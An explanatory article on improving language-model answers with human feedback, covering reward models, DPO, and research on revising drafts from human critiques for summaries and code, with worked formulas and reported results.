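# Revising Language Model Answers from Human Feedback, One Edit at a Time

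## How language models learn from human judgements

Feedback-driven revision is a way to improve the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person points out what is wrong with an answer, a model rewrites it to address the criticism, and developers can then train the model on the original and revised answers. The method is part of a wider field, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which researchers have used people's judgements to shape language models since about 2019. Most work in that field has asked people to pick the better of two answers, which is simpler than criticising one.

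### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and it does so piece by piece. The pieces, or tokens, are words or parts of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, in view of everything before it. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

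Here π is the model and T is the number of tokens in the answer. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 make an answer with probability 0.02. For long answers the product becomes very small, so in practice people work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. An answer of 300 tokens with a probability of 0.67 each has a natural log-probability of about −120. To produce an answer, the program draws one token at a time according to the token probabilities, so the same question asked twice usually gets two different answers.

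Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, raises the probability that the model gives to a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. For example, it may continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

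Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual remedy. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training on them with the same kind of loss, −log π(y|x), where a loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. They count only the answer's tokens, since the model doesn't need to predict users' questions. Each step makes the target answer more probable, which works well if somebody can supply a good one. But the examples contain no information about which other answers would have been worse, or by how much.

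### Comparisons and reward models

People can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which they tested on simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Contractors watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, though it is far from obvious how to write a scoring rule for one by hand. The team also considered asking for numerical scores, but found comparisons easier for people in some settings and just as useful.

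To train on such choices, one first fits a reward model: a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r(x,y). The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old piece of statistics for ranking things from pairwise contests:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer y_w (the "winner") to y_l (the "loser"). It depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance that the person prefers y_w, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The data are preference pairs,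 each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made this the standard way to train chatbots. Working at OpenAI with about 40 contractors, they first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The team fitted a reward model to these rankings, had the language model answer new prompts, and used reinforcement learning to make answers that the reward model scored highly more probable. The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

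The reinforcement learning step needs a brake. A reward model is only a rough imitation of human judgement, and a language model that drifts far enough will find strange answers that the reward model happens to score highly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

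E is the average over prompts and the model's answers to them. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, normally the model after SFT. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty for this change.

### Direct preference optimization

The full recipe requires fitting a separate reward model and having the language model generate text throughout training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that one can skip most of this by training the language model directly on preference pairs, a method they called DPO.

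The argument starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of each answer is its probability under the old model multiplied by e^(r/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

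As it stands the formula is useless in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. But one can turn it around and solve for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The impossible sum cancels. What is left is the implicit reward:

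$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model, and a negative one if it has become less probable. Putting this into the loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

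This is the loss for one preference pair, and training lowers its average over all pairs in the dataset. π is the model being trained, and the other symbols mean the same as before.

Take a single pair, with β = 0.1 and log-probabilities of a plausible size for answers a few hundred tokens long:

| | Log-probability under π_ref | Log-probability under π, after some training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
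| Preferred answer y_w | −120 | −115 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Rejected answer y_l | −118 | −123 | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 |

At the start π and π_ref are identical, both rewards are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After the training in the table the rewards differ by 1, σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss has fallen to 0.313. DPO multiplies each update by σ(r(x,y_l) − r(x,y_w)), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 in the table, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly get larger updates. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can cause the model's output to degenerate.

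The loss would be the same 0.313 if the two log-probabilities had gone to −125 and −133, even though the preferred answer would then be about 150 times less probable than before. This loophole explains some of DPO's failures.

DPO has not replaced reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that it did slightly worse in several controlled comparisons, but that developers keep using it because it is simple to run and takes less compute. He argues that the choice of data matters far more than the choice among such algorithms. Much of that data no longer comes from people. Public preference datasets mostly contain judgements made by other language models, while the leading companies still guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

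### What a comparison leaves out

For an example of what people have to judge, consider an answer that CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, print in their appendix. The source, meaning the document that the answer is supposed to rest on, is a customer's review of a restaurant named Nacho Daddy. The task was, in effect, to work out what the reviewer had expected of the meal and to compare that with trends in dining. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote the draft, which is the original answer before any revision. After a sentence about the reviewer's disappointment, it makes four points:

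1. *High expectations for nachos.* The restaurant had seemed the best solution to a craving, so the reviewer values the "quality and variety" of its nachos.
2. *Desire for generous toppings.* The pile of Spicy Buffalo Nachos was large but had too little topping per chip, so the reviewer expects plenty of topping.
3. *Customization.* Next time the reviewer would order the Fajita Salad without cheese.
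4. *Value for money.* The carne asada tacos were on the small side, so the reviewer expects enough food for the price.

The draft then turns to dining trends.

Now suppose the model produces a second answer, B, which is half as long as the draft and has no numbered list. B explains the complaint about toppings better and includes a specific remark about dining trends, but it describes the tacos as large. An annotator weighs these differences and picks B. The label in the dataset is "B over the draft", which doesn't show that the better explanation of the toppings complaint decided the choice, or that the annotator disliked B's sentence about the tacos.

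The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a DPO update pushes up the mistaken claim about large tacos along with the good remark on trends, and pushes down the draft's correct sentence about small ones. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe this as a problem of credit assignment, because paired answers differ in many ways and some of those differences are irrelevant to the preference. With enough pairs, accidental differences should roughly cancel, because errors about tacos will appear in rejected answers too, but differences that tend to accompany the preferred answer do not. Length is a notorious example, and Lambert lists it with formatting habits and flattery among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

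A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer was good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the winner deserves 8 and the loser 6. Making the winners more probable could make this model worse. The worry is realistic because about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the researchers wanted to improve.

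The judgements themselves are also hard to make. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) points out that people struggle to compare long texts reliably when each has a different mix of faults, and that one number per text gives little information for training. CH-Wang and colleagues found that a plain comparison of two long answers took an average of 419 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the robot clips. Their annotators' agreement on the winner had a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the annotators chose the first and second answers about equally often, two of them agreed roughly 73% of the time, almost exactly the rate Ouyang and colleagues found among their contractors. A single yes-or-no label therefore takes about seven minutes of careful reading, and another reader would reverse it in about a quarter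 of cases. Asking for a graded verdict ("much better", "slightly better") provides a little more information, although Lambert notes that projects which collected such grades have often reduced them to a plain winner and loser before training.

### Kinds of feedback, from a click to a rewrite

A comparison is the easiest kind of feedback to record, because the annotator only has to click on the draft or the alternative answer, B. The annotator's effort goes into reading the answers, and the click doesn't record most of what they noticed while reading.

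A critique is a person's written statement of what is wrong with an answer or part of it. For example, an annotator might write, "The point about toppings is thin, and I can't find anything in the review about variety." A critique contains the reasons that a comparison lacks, and it doesn't require a second answer. But critiques are harder to train on, because neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor the DPO loss has a term for a written comment. A person or a model must first convert the comment into a number, a preference pair or a better answer. In imitation learning from language feedback, for instance, a model uses the comment to rewrite its answer and then trains on the rewrite.

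Annotators can also show where each fault lies by marking spans, which are continuous stretches of the answer. In the draft about Nacho Daddy, the annotator could highlight "and variety" in point 1 as misrepresenting the source and the conclusion of point 2 as lacking useful detail. Leaving points 3 and 4 unmarked does not prove them faultless, since the annotator may not have bothered to mark them, but it does separate them from the passages the annotator objected to. When CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark spans and tick reasons from a checklist as well as compare the answers, the time per pair rose by only 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds, presumably because the annotators had already found the faults while deciding which answer was better.

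A direct human edit is the most complete form of feedback. Here the annotator deletes "and variety" and writes a fuller explanation of why toppings matter to someone eating nachos. The edited text can serve as a target for SFT, or as the preferred text in a pair with the original draft. Because the two texts share most of their wording, there are far fewer accidental differences to interfere with training. But writing good prose takes time and skill, and CH-Wang and colleagues consider human editing mentally taxing and hard to scale. A person may also write sentences that the model would almost never produce. CH-Wang and colleagues hope that text the model generated itself is easier for it to learn from, because the model can already produce it.

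Writing the new text is the part of an edit that takes the most effort, and a language model can do it easily. An annotator who has marked "and variety" and explained the objection has already supplied the judgement that the model lacked. The model that wrote the draft could then try to make the edit, given the critique and the restaurant review. How much can be gained by having the model use a person's critique to improve its answer?

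## Revising a draft from a human critique and the source

Researchers first measured this gain in 2022, on short summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the revised summary to the draft about two times in three when the model saw a critique and the researchers kept the most promising of several attempts. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in these early experiments, so the old failure rates don't show how well a current model revises. But the experiments included controls that help separate the effect of the critique from the effect of simply telling the model to do better.

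### What the reviser receives

In feedback-conditioned revision, a language model called the reviser writes a new answer in view of four pieces of text: an instruction I, the source s, the draft a0 and the critique c. In symbols:

$$a_1 \sim \rho(\,\cdot \mid I, s, a_0, c)$$

Here ρ is the reviser, and ~ means that the program samples the new answer a1 from the reviser's probability distribution. The reviser may be the model that wrote the draft, and it needs no special training if it can follow instructions. The program puts the four texts into one prompt, and the reviser generates a1 as the continuation.

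*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which the task is to summarise a story's setting. The source story is about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words identify him as "Minecraft Steve". The draft places the story in a medieval kingdom and adds two sentences about the king and the narrator. According to the critique, the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The revision adds that the kingdom is "in the video game Minecraft" and keeps the rest almost word for word.

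Each input contributed to this revision. Without the critique, the reviser would have had to notice by itself that the draft's description of the medieval kingdom was missing something. The name "Minecraft" is in the source but not in the critique, so a reviser without the source would have had to leave the name out or guess it. The draft supplied the sentences about the king and the narrator, which a model writing from scratch would have had no reason to reproduce. The instruction tells the reviser what to do with the other three texts, and without it a model might answer the critic or add a second critique.

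How much a reviser needs the source depends on the criticism. In the draft about Nacho Daddy, a reviser could delete "and variety" without seeing the restaurant review, but would need the review to explain the complaint about toppings more fully without inventing details.

Three other ways of getting a new answer are easy to confuse with this one:

| Method | Who writes the new answer | What the writer works from |
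|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | A model | The task and the source |
| Revision without a critique | A model | The task, the source and the draft |
| Feedback-conditioned revision | A model | The task, the source, the draft and a critique |
| Human editing | A person | The task, the source, the draft and the person's own judgement |

Regeneration means asking the model the original question again, which may repeat the old fault and lose the good parts of the draft. Revision without a critique is the natural control for revision with one, because the two differ only in that input. Saunders and colleagues call the first "direct refinement" and the second "conditional refinement".

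### A test with one right answer

Most revisions are hard to grade because a text can be improved in many ways. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) therefore began *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* with a task that has a single correct result. A program assembled sentences such as "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot", each with one to ten insults from a list of 25. The model had to remove the one to three insults named in the prompt and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

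GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded in 38.5% of cases. The version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded in 8.7%, and the two smaller ones in about 1%. Versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions did no better, with 35.6% for the largest. The team concluded that only the largest models could use a critique, and worked only with those afterward.

Exact matching is a harsh standard. In the printed example, the word to remove is "jerk" and the target is "such a nice person and an idiot", which also drops a comma from the original sentence. A model that removed the word but kept the comma would presumably have failed. The researchers didn't break the results down by the number of words to remove, so the test doesn't show whether removing three words was harder than removing one.

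### From 100 critiques to 5,000

For a realistic task, the team used Reddit posts, many of them about relationship troubles. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 wrote a draft summary of each post, and two of the researchers wrote critiques of 100 drafts. The same model then revised the drafts, using a prompt that contained an instruction, the post and its title, the draft, the critique, and a label to introduce the new summary. The instruction was to write a summary that was coherent, accurate, concise and detailed, and that above all incorporated the feedback. Because this called for general improvement as well as a specific repair, the model could also change things that nobody had criticised.

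One draft covers only whether the author should ask her "committed" boyfriend if he lied about visiting an old flame. In a six-sentence critique, a person told the reviser to drop the word "committed", place the visit early in the relationship, mention that the boyfriend denied it when both of them were drunk, mention his earlier lies, and explain why she hesitates to raise the matter again. The revision that the researchers' method selected more or less makes the first four changes, omits the fifth, and adds that the matter has been bothering her. A revision made without the critique keeps "committed" and adds only that she is torn about asking.

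The critique in this example is several times as long as the draft and contains most of the facts the revision needed, so the reviser's job was closer to compressing the critique than to rereading the post.

A year later, the group repeated the work on a larger scale in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), using 5,000 critiques by hired annotators. The annotators were told to describe the draft's most important shortcoming as briefly as possible. The critiques averaged 20 tokens and the drafts 29. About 77% of the critiques concerned missing information and 16% concerned inaccuracies. For 92% of the drafts, the annotator reported no other important shortcoming, so the reviser usually had one main thing to fix. That is easier to arrange for a summary of one or two sentences than for an answer of several hundred words.

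Writing a critique took an average of 183 seconds, and writing an ideal summary from scratch took 196, so a critique saves almost no time on texts this short. The argument for critiques depends on longer answers, where pointing out a fault should take much less time than rewriting the text around it.

### Choosing among several revisions

Revisions vary from one sample to the next, so it makes sense to generate several and keep the best. In 2022 the team sampled 20 revisions per draft and kept the one whose text embedding was closest to that of the critique. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. This method is reasonable if the critique describes what the better text should contain, as the researchers' own critiques usually did.

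The rule works badly for other kinds of critique. If an annotator writes that the restaurant review contains nothing about variety, a revision that still mentions variety will probably resemble the critique more closely than one that no longer does.

In 2023 the team compared the embedding method with a model judge. The judge was the same instruction-tuned GPT-3, which received the post, the draft, the critique and one revision, along with the question whether the new summary incorporated the feedback. The score is the probability of a positive answer:

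$$R(a_1 \mid s, a_0, c) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Because such scores depend on the wording of the question, the team averaged them over five prompts. It then sampled five revisions for each draft and had people rank them. The table shows how often people preferred the selected revision to one picked at random, with a tie counting as half a win. The ± values are standard errors.

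| Rule for choosing | Preferred to a random revision |
|---|---|
| Closest to the critique by embedding | 48.3% ± 3.0 |
| Model judge, average of five prompts | 56.0% ± 3.0 |
| Reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons | 63.3% ± 2.7 |
| Longest revision | 65.0% ± 2.7 |

The embedding method was no better than chance, which Scheurer and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of critiques from 31 annotators. The judge helped somewhat, although its individual prompts ranged from 50% to 58%. Choosing the longest revision (last row) beat the judge. Annotators asked for missing information in 77% of the critiques, and a longer summary was more likely to contain it. People may also like longer summaries for bad reasons. The team still used the judge, because a rule about length suits only this task. Such a rule would be useless when an annotator asks for a deletion.

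### How much the critique contributes

A revised summary may be better than the draft only because the model had a second try. To test for this, the 2022 experiment included revisions made without a critique, and one of the researchers checked which revisions incorporated points from the critique. With the critique and selection by embedding, 72% of the revisions incorporated at least one point. Without the critique, 15% happened to fix something the critic had mentioned.

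The quality ratings show the same pattern. People preferred the selected revisions to the drafts 67% of the time, and randomly chosen revisions made from a critique 60.5% of the time. Revisions made without a critique were about level with the drafts, at 50.3%, and in many of these cases the model had returned the draft unchanged.

The comparison of 72% with 15% changes two things at once, since only the revisions with a critique went through selection. The 2023 experiment separated them:

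| Summary | Preferred to the draft | Deals with the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision from a critique, picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revision from a critique, picked by the model judge | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Summary written by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The critique raised the share of revisions that addressed its main point by about 19 percentage points, and selection added another 8. The critique's effect on overall quality was smaller, at 4.5 points, or only about 1.5 standard errors. This time the model improved its drafts noticeably even without help.

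The human summaries reached only 74%, even though the same annotator wrote the critique and the ideal summary for each post. A rate of 57.4% is therefore less poor than it sounds for a model that was given the critique. Some of the shortfall probably comes from judges being unsure what counts as addressing a point, or from the 48-token limit on every summary.

Critiques made revisions worse when the draft was already good. In the 2022 evaluation, people ranked five summaries of each post: the draft, three kinds of revision and the Reddit user's own summary. When the draft came fourth, a revision from a critique beat it 83% of the time, against 49% for a revision without one. When the draft came second, the revision from a critique won only 7.8% of the time, against 31% for the one without. Some of this drop is expected, because a draft in second place has lost to only one of its four rivals,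 but that doesn't explain why the revisions with a critique did so much worse than those without. Revisions that copy the draft may account for some of the gap, because a tie counts as half a win. Scheurer and colleagues point out that a good summary leaves less room for improvement. A reviser that has received a critique will also usually change something, and a change is more likely to make a good summary worse.

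Saunders and colleagues dealt with this problem by letting the model keep its original answer if it rated the revision as worse. In their experiments at OpenAI, unlike in the Reddit work, the model wrote the critiques itself. They trained it on human examples of answers, critiques and revisions, then compared revisions made with and without a critique. Critiques helped if the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful, but an unselected critique gave no clear advantage over revising without one. Large models improved their answers by either method, while small ones gained little or nothing.

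Writing and rating critiques takes computing time that could be used for more revisions. When the researchers had the model make eight direct refinements and keep the best, the results may have been better than those from critiques. This is a serious objection to self-written critiques, because the model could have drawn on the same knowledge while revising. It has less force against human critiques, which can contain a judgement the model would not have reached however many times it tried.

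### Training on the chosen revisions

A critique of one draft helps one reader. To make the improvement permanent, developers can train the model on the revisions, so that it writes better answers when no critic is present. The 2023 paper calls this imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). One round works as follows:

1. For each source s, the model π_θ writes a draft a0. The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
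2. A person writes a critique c of the draft.
3. The reviser ρ produces N revisions from the source, the draft and the critique.
4. The program scores the revisions with R and keeps the best one, a\*.
5. When every source has its a\*, developers fine-tune π_θ to produce a\* from s alone.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the revisions as targets. The training data doesn't include the drafts or the critiques. Developers can then collect critiques of the fine-tuned model's answers and start another round.

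Scheurer and colleagues derive this procedure from a more general aim. Imagine an ideal model that gives each answer a probability in proportion to its quality:

$$p^*_s(a) \propto e^{\beta R(a \mid s)}$$

R(a|s) is the quality of answer a as people would judge it, and β controls how strongly the ideal model favours the best answers. (This β multiplies the reward, whereas the β in DPO divides it.) Training should bring π_θ as close as possible to the ideal model, which means minimising the KL divergence from p\* to π_θ. Since p\* doesn't depend on θ, this amounts to minimising the following loss:

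$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_s \sum_a p^*_s(a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, and nobody has the ideal model to sample from. The standard way round this is importance sampling. One draws answers from some other distribution q, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference by giving each answer the weight p\*(a)/q(a):

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_s\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q_s}\left[\frac{p^*_s(a)}{q_s(a)}\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

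In principle almost any proposal will do. But if good answers are rare under q, the estimate depends on a few samples with enormous weights. So the proposal should already resemble the ideal model, and this is where the critique comes in. Writing a draft, having a person criticise it and revising it is a way of sampling from

$$q_s(a_1) = \sum_{a_0,\, c} \pi_\theta(a_0 \mid s)\; p(c \mid s, a_0)\; \rho(a_1 \mid s, a_0, c)$$

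where p(c|s,a0) is the probability that a person would write critique c about this draft. The critique moves the proposal towards answers that people like.

A usable method requires three more steps, each of which is an assumption or an approximation. Nobody can calculate q(a1), because that would mean summing over every possible draft and every critique a person might write. The team assumes that q(a1) is the same for all the sampled revisions, because good human feedback makes them all about equally good. This assumption is convenient, but equally good revisions can differ in probability. If one is ten times as probable as another, the correct weights would cancel that advantage, but constant weights don't. The trained model will therefore learn the reviser's habits along with the improvements.

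Next, the team uses the judge's score, R(a1|s,a0,c), in place of the revision's quality, R(a1|s). This in effect treats a revision as good if it incorporates the critique, so a revision that fixes the criticised passage but spoils another could still get a high score.

Each revision's weight is now its share of the total, e^(βR) divided by the sum of e^(βR) over all the samples. Take three revisions with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. At β = 1 their weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. At β = 50 they are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0. The final approximation lets β go to infinity, so that only the best sample counts:

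$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_s\, \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$$

This is the familiar loss of supervised fine-tuning. The team says the ideal model spreads its probability over many good answers, and presents this as an advantage over reinforcement learning. With an infinite β, however, the ideal model would give only the best answer to each prompt, so the derivation no longer supports that claim. It still gives a reason to think of revisions as sensible training targets, but whether they produce a better model has to be tested by experiment.

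### What the training achieved

The first results came in 2022, when the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 selected revisions and tested it on 100 new posts. The trained model's summaries beat the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% after training on the unrevised drafts and 35% for the instruction-tuned model that wrote those drafts. The paper describes this as roughly human-level summarisation from 100 critiques, but the standard errors were about 5 points and a single author judged the summaries.

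The result did not replicate in 2023 with hired annotators and 698 test posts. After training on 100 revisions, the model beat human summaries 19.6% of the time, the same as after training on 100 drafts and slightly less often than the instruction-tuned model. The human summaries were harder to beat, since people preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time, but that doesn't explain why training on revisions no longer worked better than training on drafts. The team mainly suspects the change in the critiques, which no longer spelled out what the revision should include.

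With 5,000 critiques, the revisions did help. The team ran two separate human evaluations, whose figures aren't directly comparable with each other:

| Model | Beats human summaries, first evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on drafts | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on selected revisions | 31.3% | 36.0% |
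| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, best of 64 by reward model | – | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions, best of 64 by reward model | – | 50.8% |

It is safer to call revisions and human summaries tied as training data, although Scheurer and colleagues stress that revisions were better. Revisions led by 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, with standard errors of nearly 2 points on each figure. Even a tie is surprising, because the human summaries were clearly better texts. This is probably because the revisions were easier for GPT-3 to learn from. Before this training, its average loss per token was 1.37 on the revisions and 1.61 on the human summaries, so the revisions were closer to what it would have written. Yet training on revisions moved the model further from its starting point than training on human summaries did, which the researchers had not expected.

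Plain comparisons did better than critiques. A reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons and used to choose the best of 64 summaries raised the win rate to 45.1%, without any fine-tuning of the model that wrote the summaries. This requires generating 64 summaries for every one a user sees. Combining the two methods worked best, which suggests critiques and comparisons contain partly different information.

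The experiments departed from the algorithm by using two models. OpenAI's instruction-tuned model wrote the drafts and revisions, but outsiders couldn't fine-tune it, so the team fine-tuned the original GPT-3 instead. The evidence that repeated rounds help is thin. When the team trained the original GPT-3 on revisions from three rounds of 100 critiques all together, it beat a model trained on 300 first-round revisions, with a win rate of 55.6%. When the team trained one model round by round, as the algorithm prescribes, the win rate was 50.9%, possibly because the model forgot the earlier rounds.

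### Repairing programs

The most awkward part of this method is deciding whether a revision is good. With computer code, automatic tests can check this, so no model judge is needed. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) applied ILF to 974 short Python exercises that came with such tests. The researchers collected critiques only for programs that failed, which avoids the risk of making good drafts worse, and kept only revisions that passed.

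One exercise is to sum the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The draft sorts the list and adds up the first three numbers. According to the critique, this finds the smallest numbers whether or not they are positive, and the program needs to ignore zero and negatives. The revision adds one line to remove those numbers and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, failed to solve 321 of the exercises in any of 30 attempts. Given a human critique of one of its failed programs and one worked example, it produced at least one correct revision in ten tries for 13.8% of the exercises. When the researchers shuffled the critiques as a control, so that each program came with a comment on some other program, the success rate fell to 4.0%. Shuffling is a stricter test than leaving the critique out because the prompt still contains a critique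 of the usual length and style, so only its relevance changes.

A success rate of 13.8% is too low to be much use, so the team trained a separate copy of CodeGen-Mono as a reviser, using 44 critiques with repairs written by people. Its success rate within ten tries was 47%. Over 30 tries it repaired 78 of 128 programs, and the team fine-tuned the original model on those 78 revisions. The table gives the results on 100 other exercises, for which the model received no critique:

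| Training data | Solved in one try | Solved in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions from the dataset | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Revisions based on human critiques | 36% | 68% |
| Critiques and revisions both by an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 | 25% | 59% |

Again the model learned at least as much from revisions of its own work as from human-written text. Training on the reference solutions did not improve its first attempts, perhaps because CodeGen-Mono assigned low probability to the style of some of them. With only 100 test exercises, the gap between 36% and 33% could easily be chance, but the gap between 36% and 22% is less likely to be.

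The choice of reviser made little difference as long as people wrote the critiques. When the researchers gave the reviser two worked examples and no extra training, the final model solved 34% of the exercises in one try with GPT-3.5 as the reviser and 32% with GPT-4. In the bottom row of the table, a model wrote the critiques too. In a sample of 50, its critiques covered 1.1 bugs on average, compared with 1.8 for the human ones, and some consisted only of "Great job!" when the program was broken. Chen and colleagues expected this gap to narrow as models improved.

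The more bugs a critique covered, the less often the trained reviser produced a working program. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting critiques that cover several bugs into separate points and having the reviser address one at a time.

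## Whether revisions carry out the critique

If a revised program passes its tests, it hardly matters whether the reviser followed the critique or solved the problem another way. Most answers don't come with tests, and judging their revisions means answering three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the critique is right, whether the revision carries it out, and whether the revised answer is better overall than the draft.

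A critique can be correct, the revision can follow it, and the answer can improve, but any one of these can fail while the other two hold. Suppose an annotator has skimmed the restaurant review and wants point 3 of the Nacho Daddy draft deleted because "the reviewer never mentions a salad". The critique is wrong, because the reviewer does mention one. But when the reviser deletes the point, the answer improves, because a plan to skip the cheese next time is weak evidence of what the reviewer expected of this meal. Now suppose the annotator rightly objects to "and variety", and the reviser keeps those words but explains the complaint about toppings much better. The answer improves, but the revision doesn't do what the annotator asked. Or the reviser deletes "and variety" but also changes the small tacos into large ones, which follows a correct critique and makes the answer worse.

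The distinction matters for training because the label on a preference pair indicates which answer is better overall, not whether the revision followed a critique.

### Feedback that is always right

Studying how well models follow a critique is easier when the critique is certain to be correct. The 2022 word-removal test met this condition but allowed each model only one attempt. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight revisions and used a simple program to report every remaining fault after each one.

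The tasks came in three kinds, with 480 cases of each. In exact-length tasks, the model had to write a text with a prescribed number of words, between 10 and 500, that contained a few specified words or phrases. The program reported the current count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and any required phrase that was missing. Required-word tasks called for certain words somewhere in the text, at given positions or at the ends of sentences. Sentence-rule tasks fixed the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. An answer a succeeded only if it met every requirement at once:

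$$J(a) = \prod_{c} c(a)$$

Each c(a) is 1 if answer a meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't, so a single missing word makes the product 0. Because the same rules produced the feedback and determined success, the feedback could not be wrong or incomplete.

Average success over the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. The table shows seven of the models:

| Model | Exact length, first draft | After one revision | After eight | Required words, after eight | Sentence rules, after eight | Average after eight |
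|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
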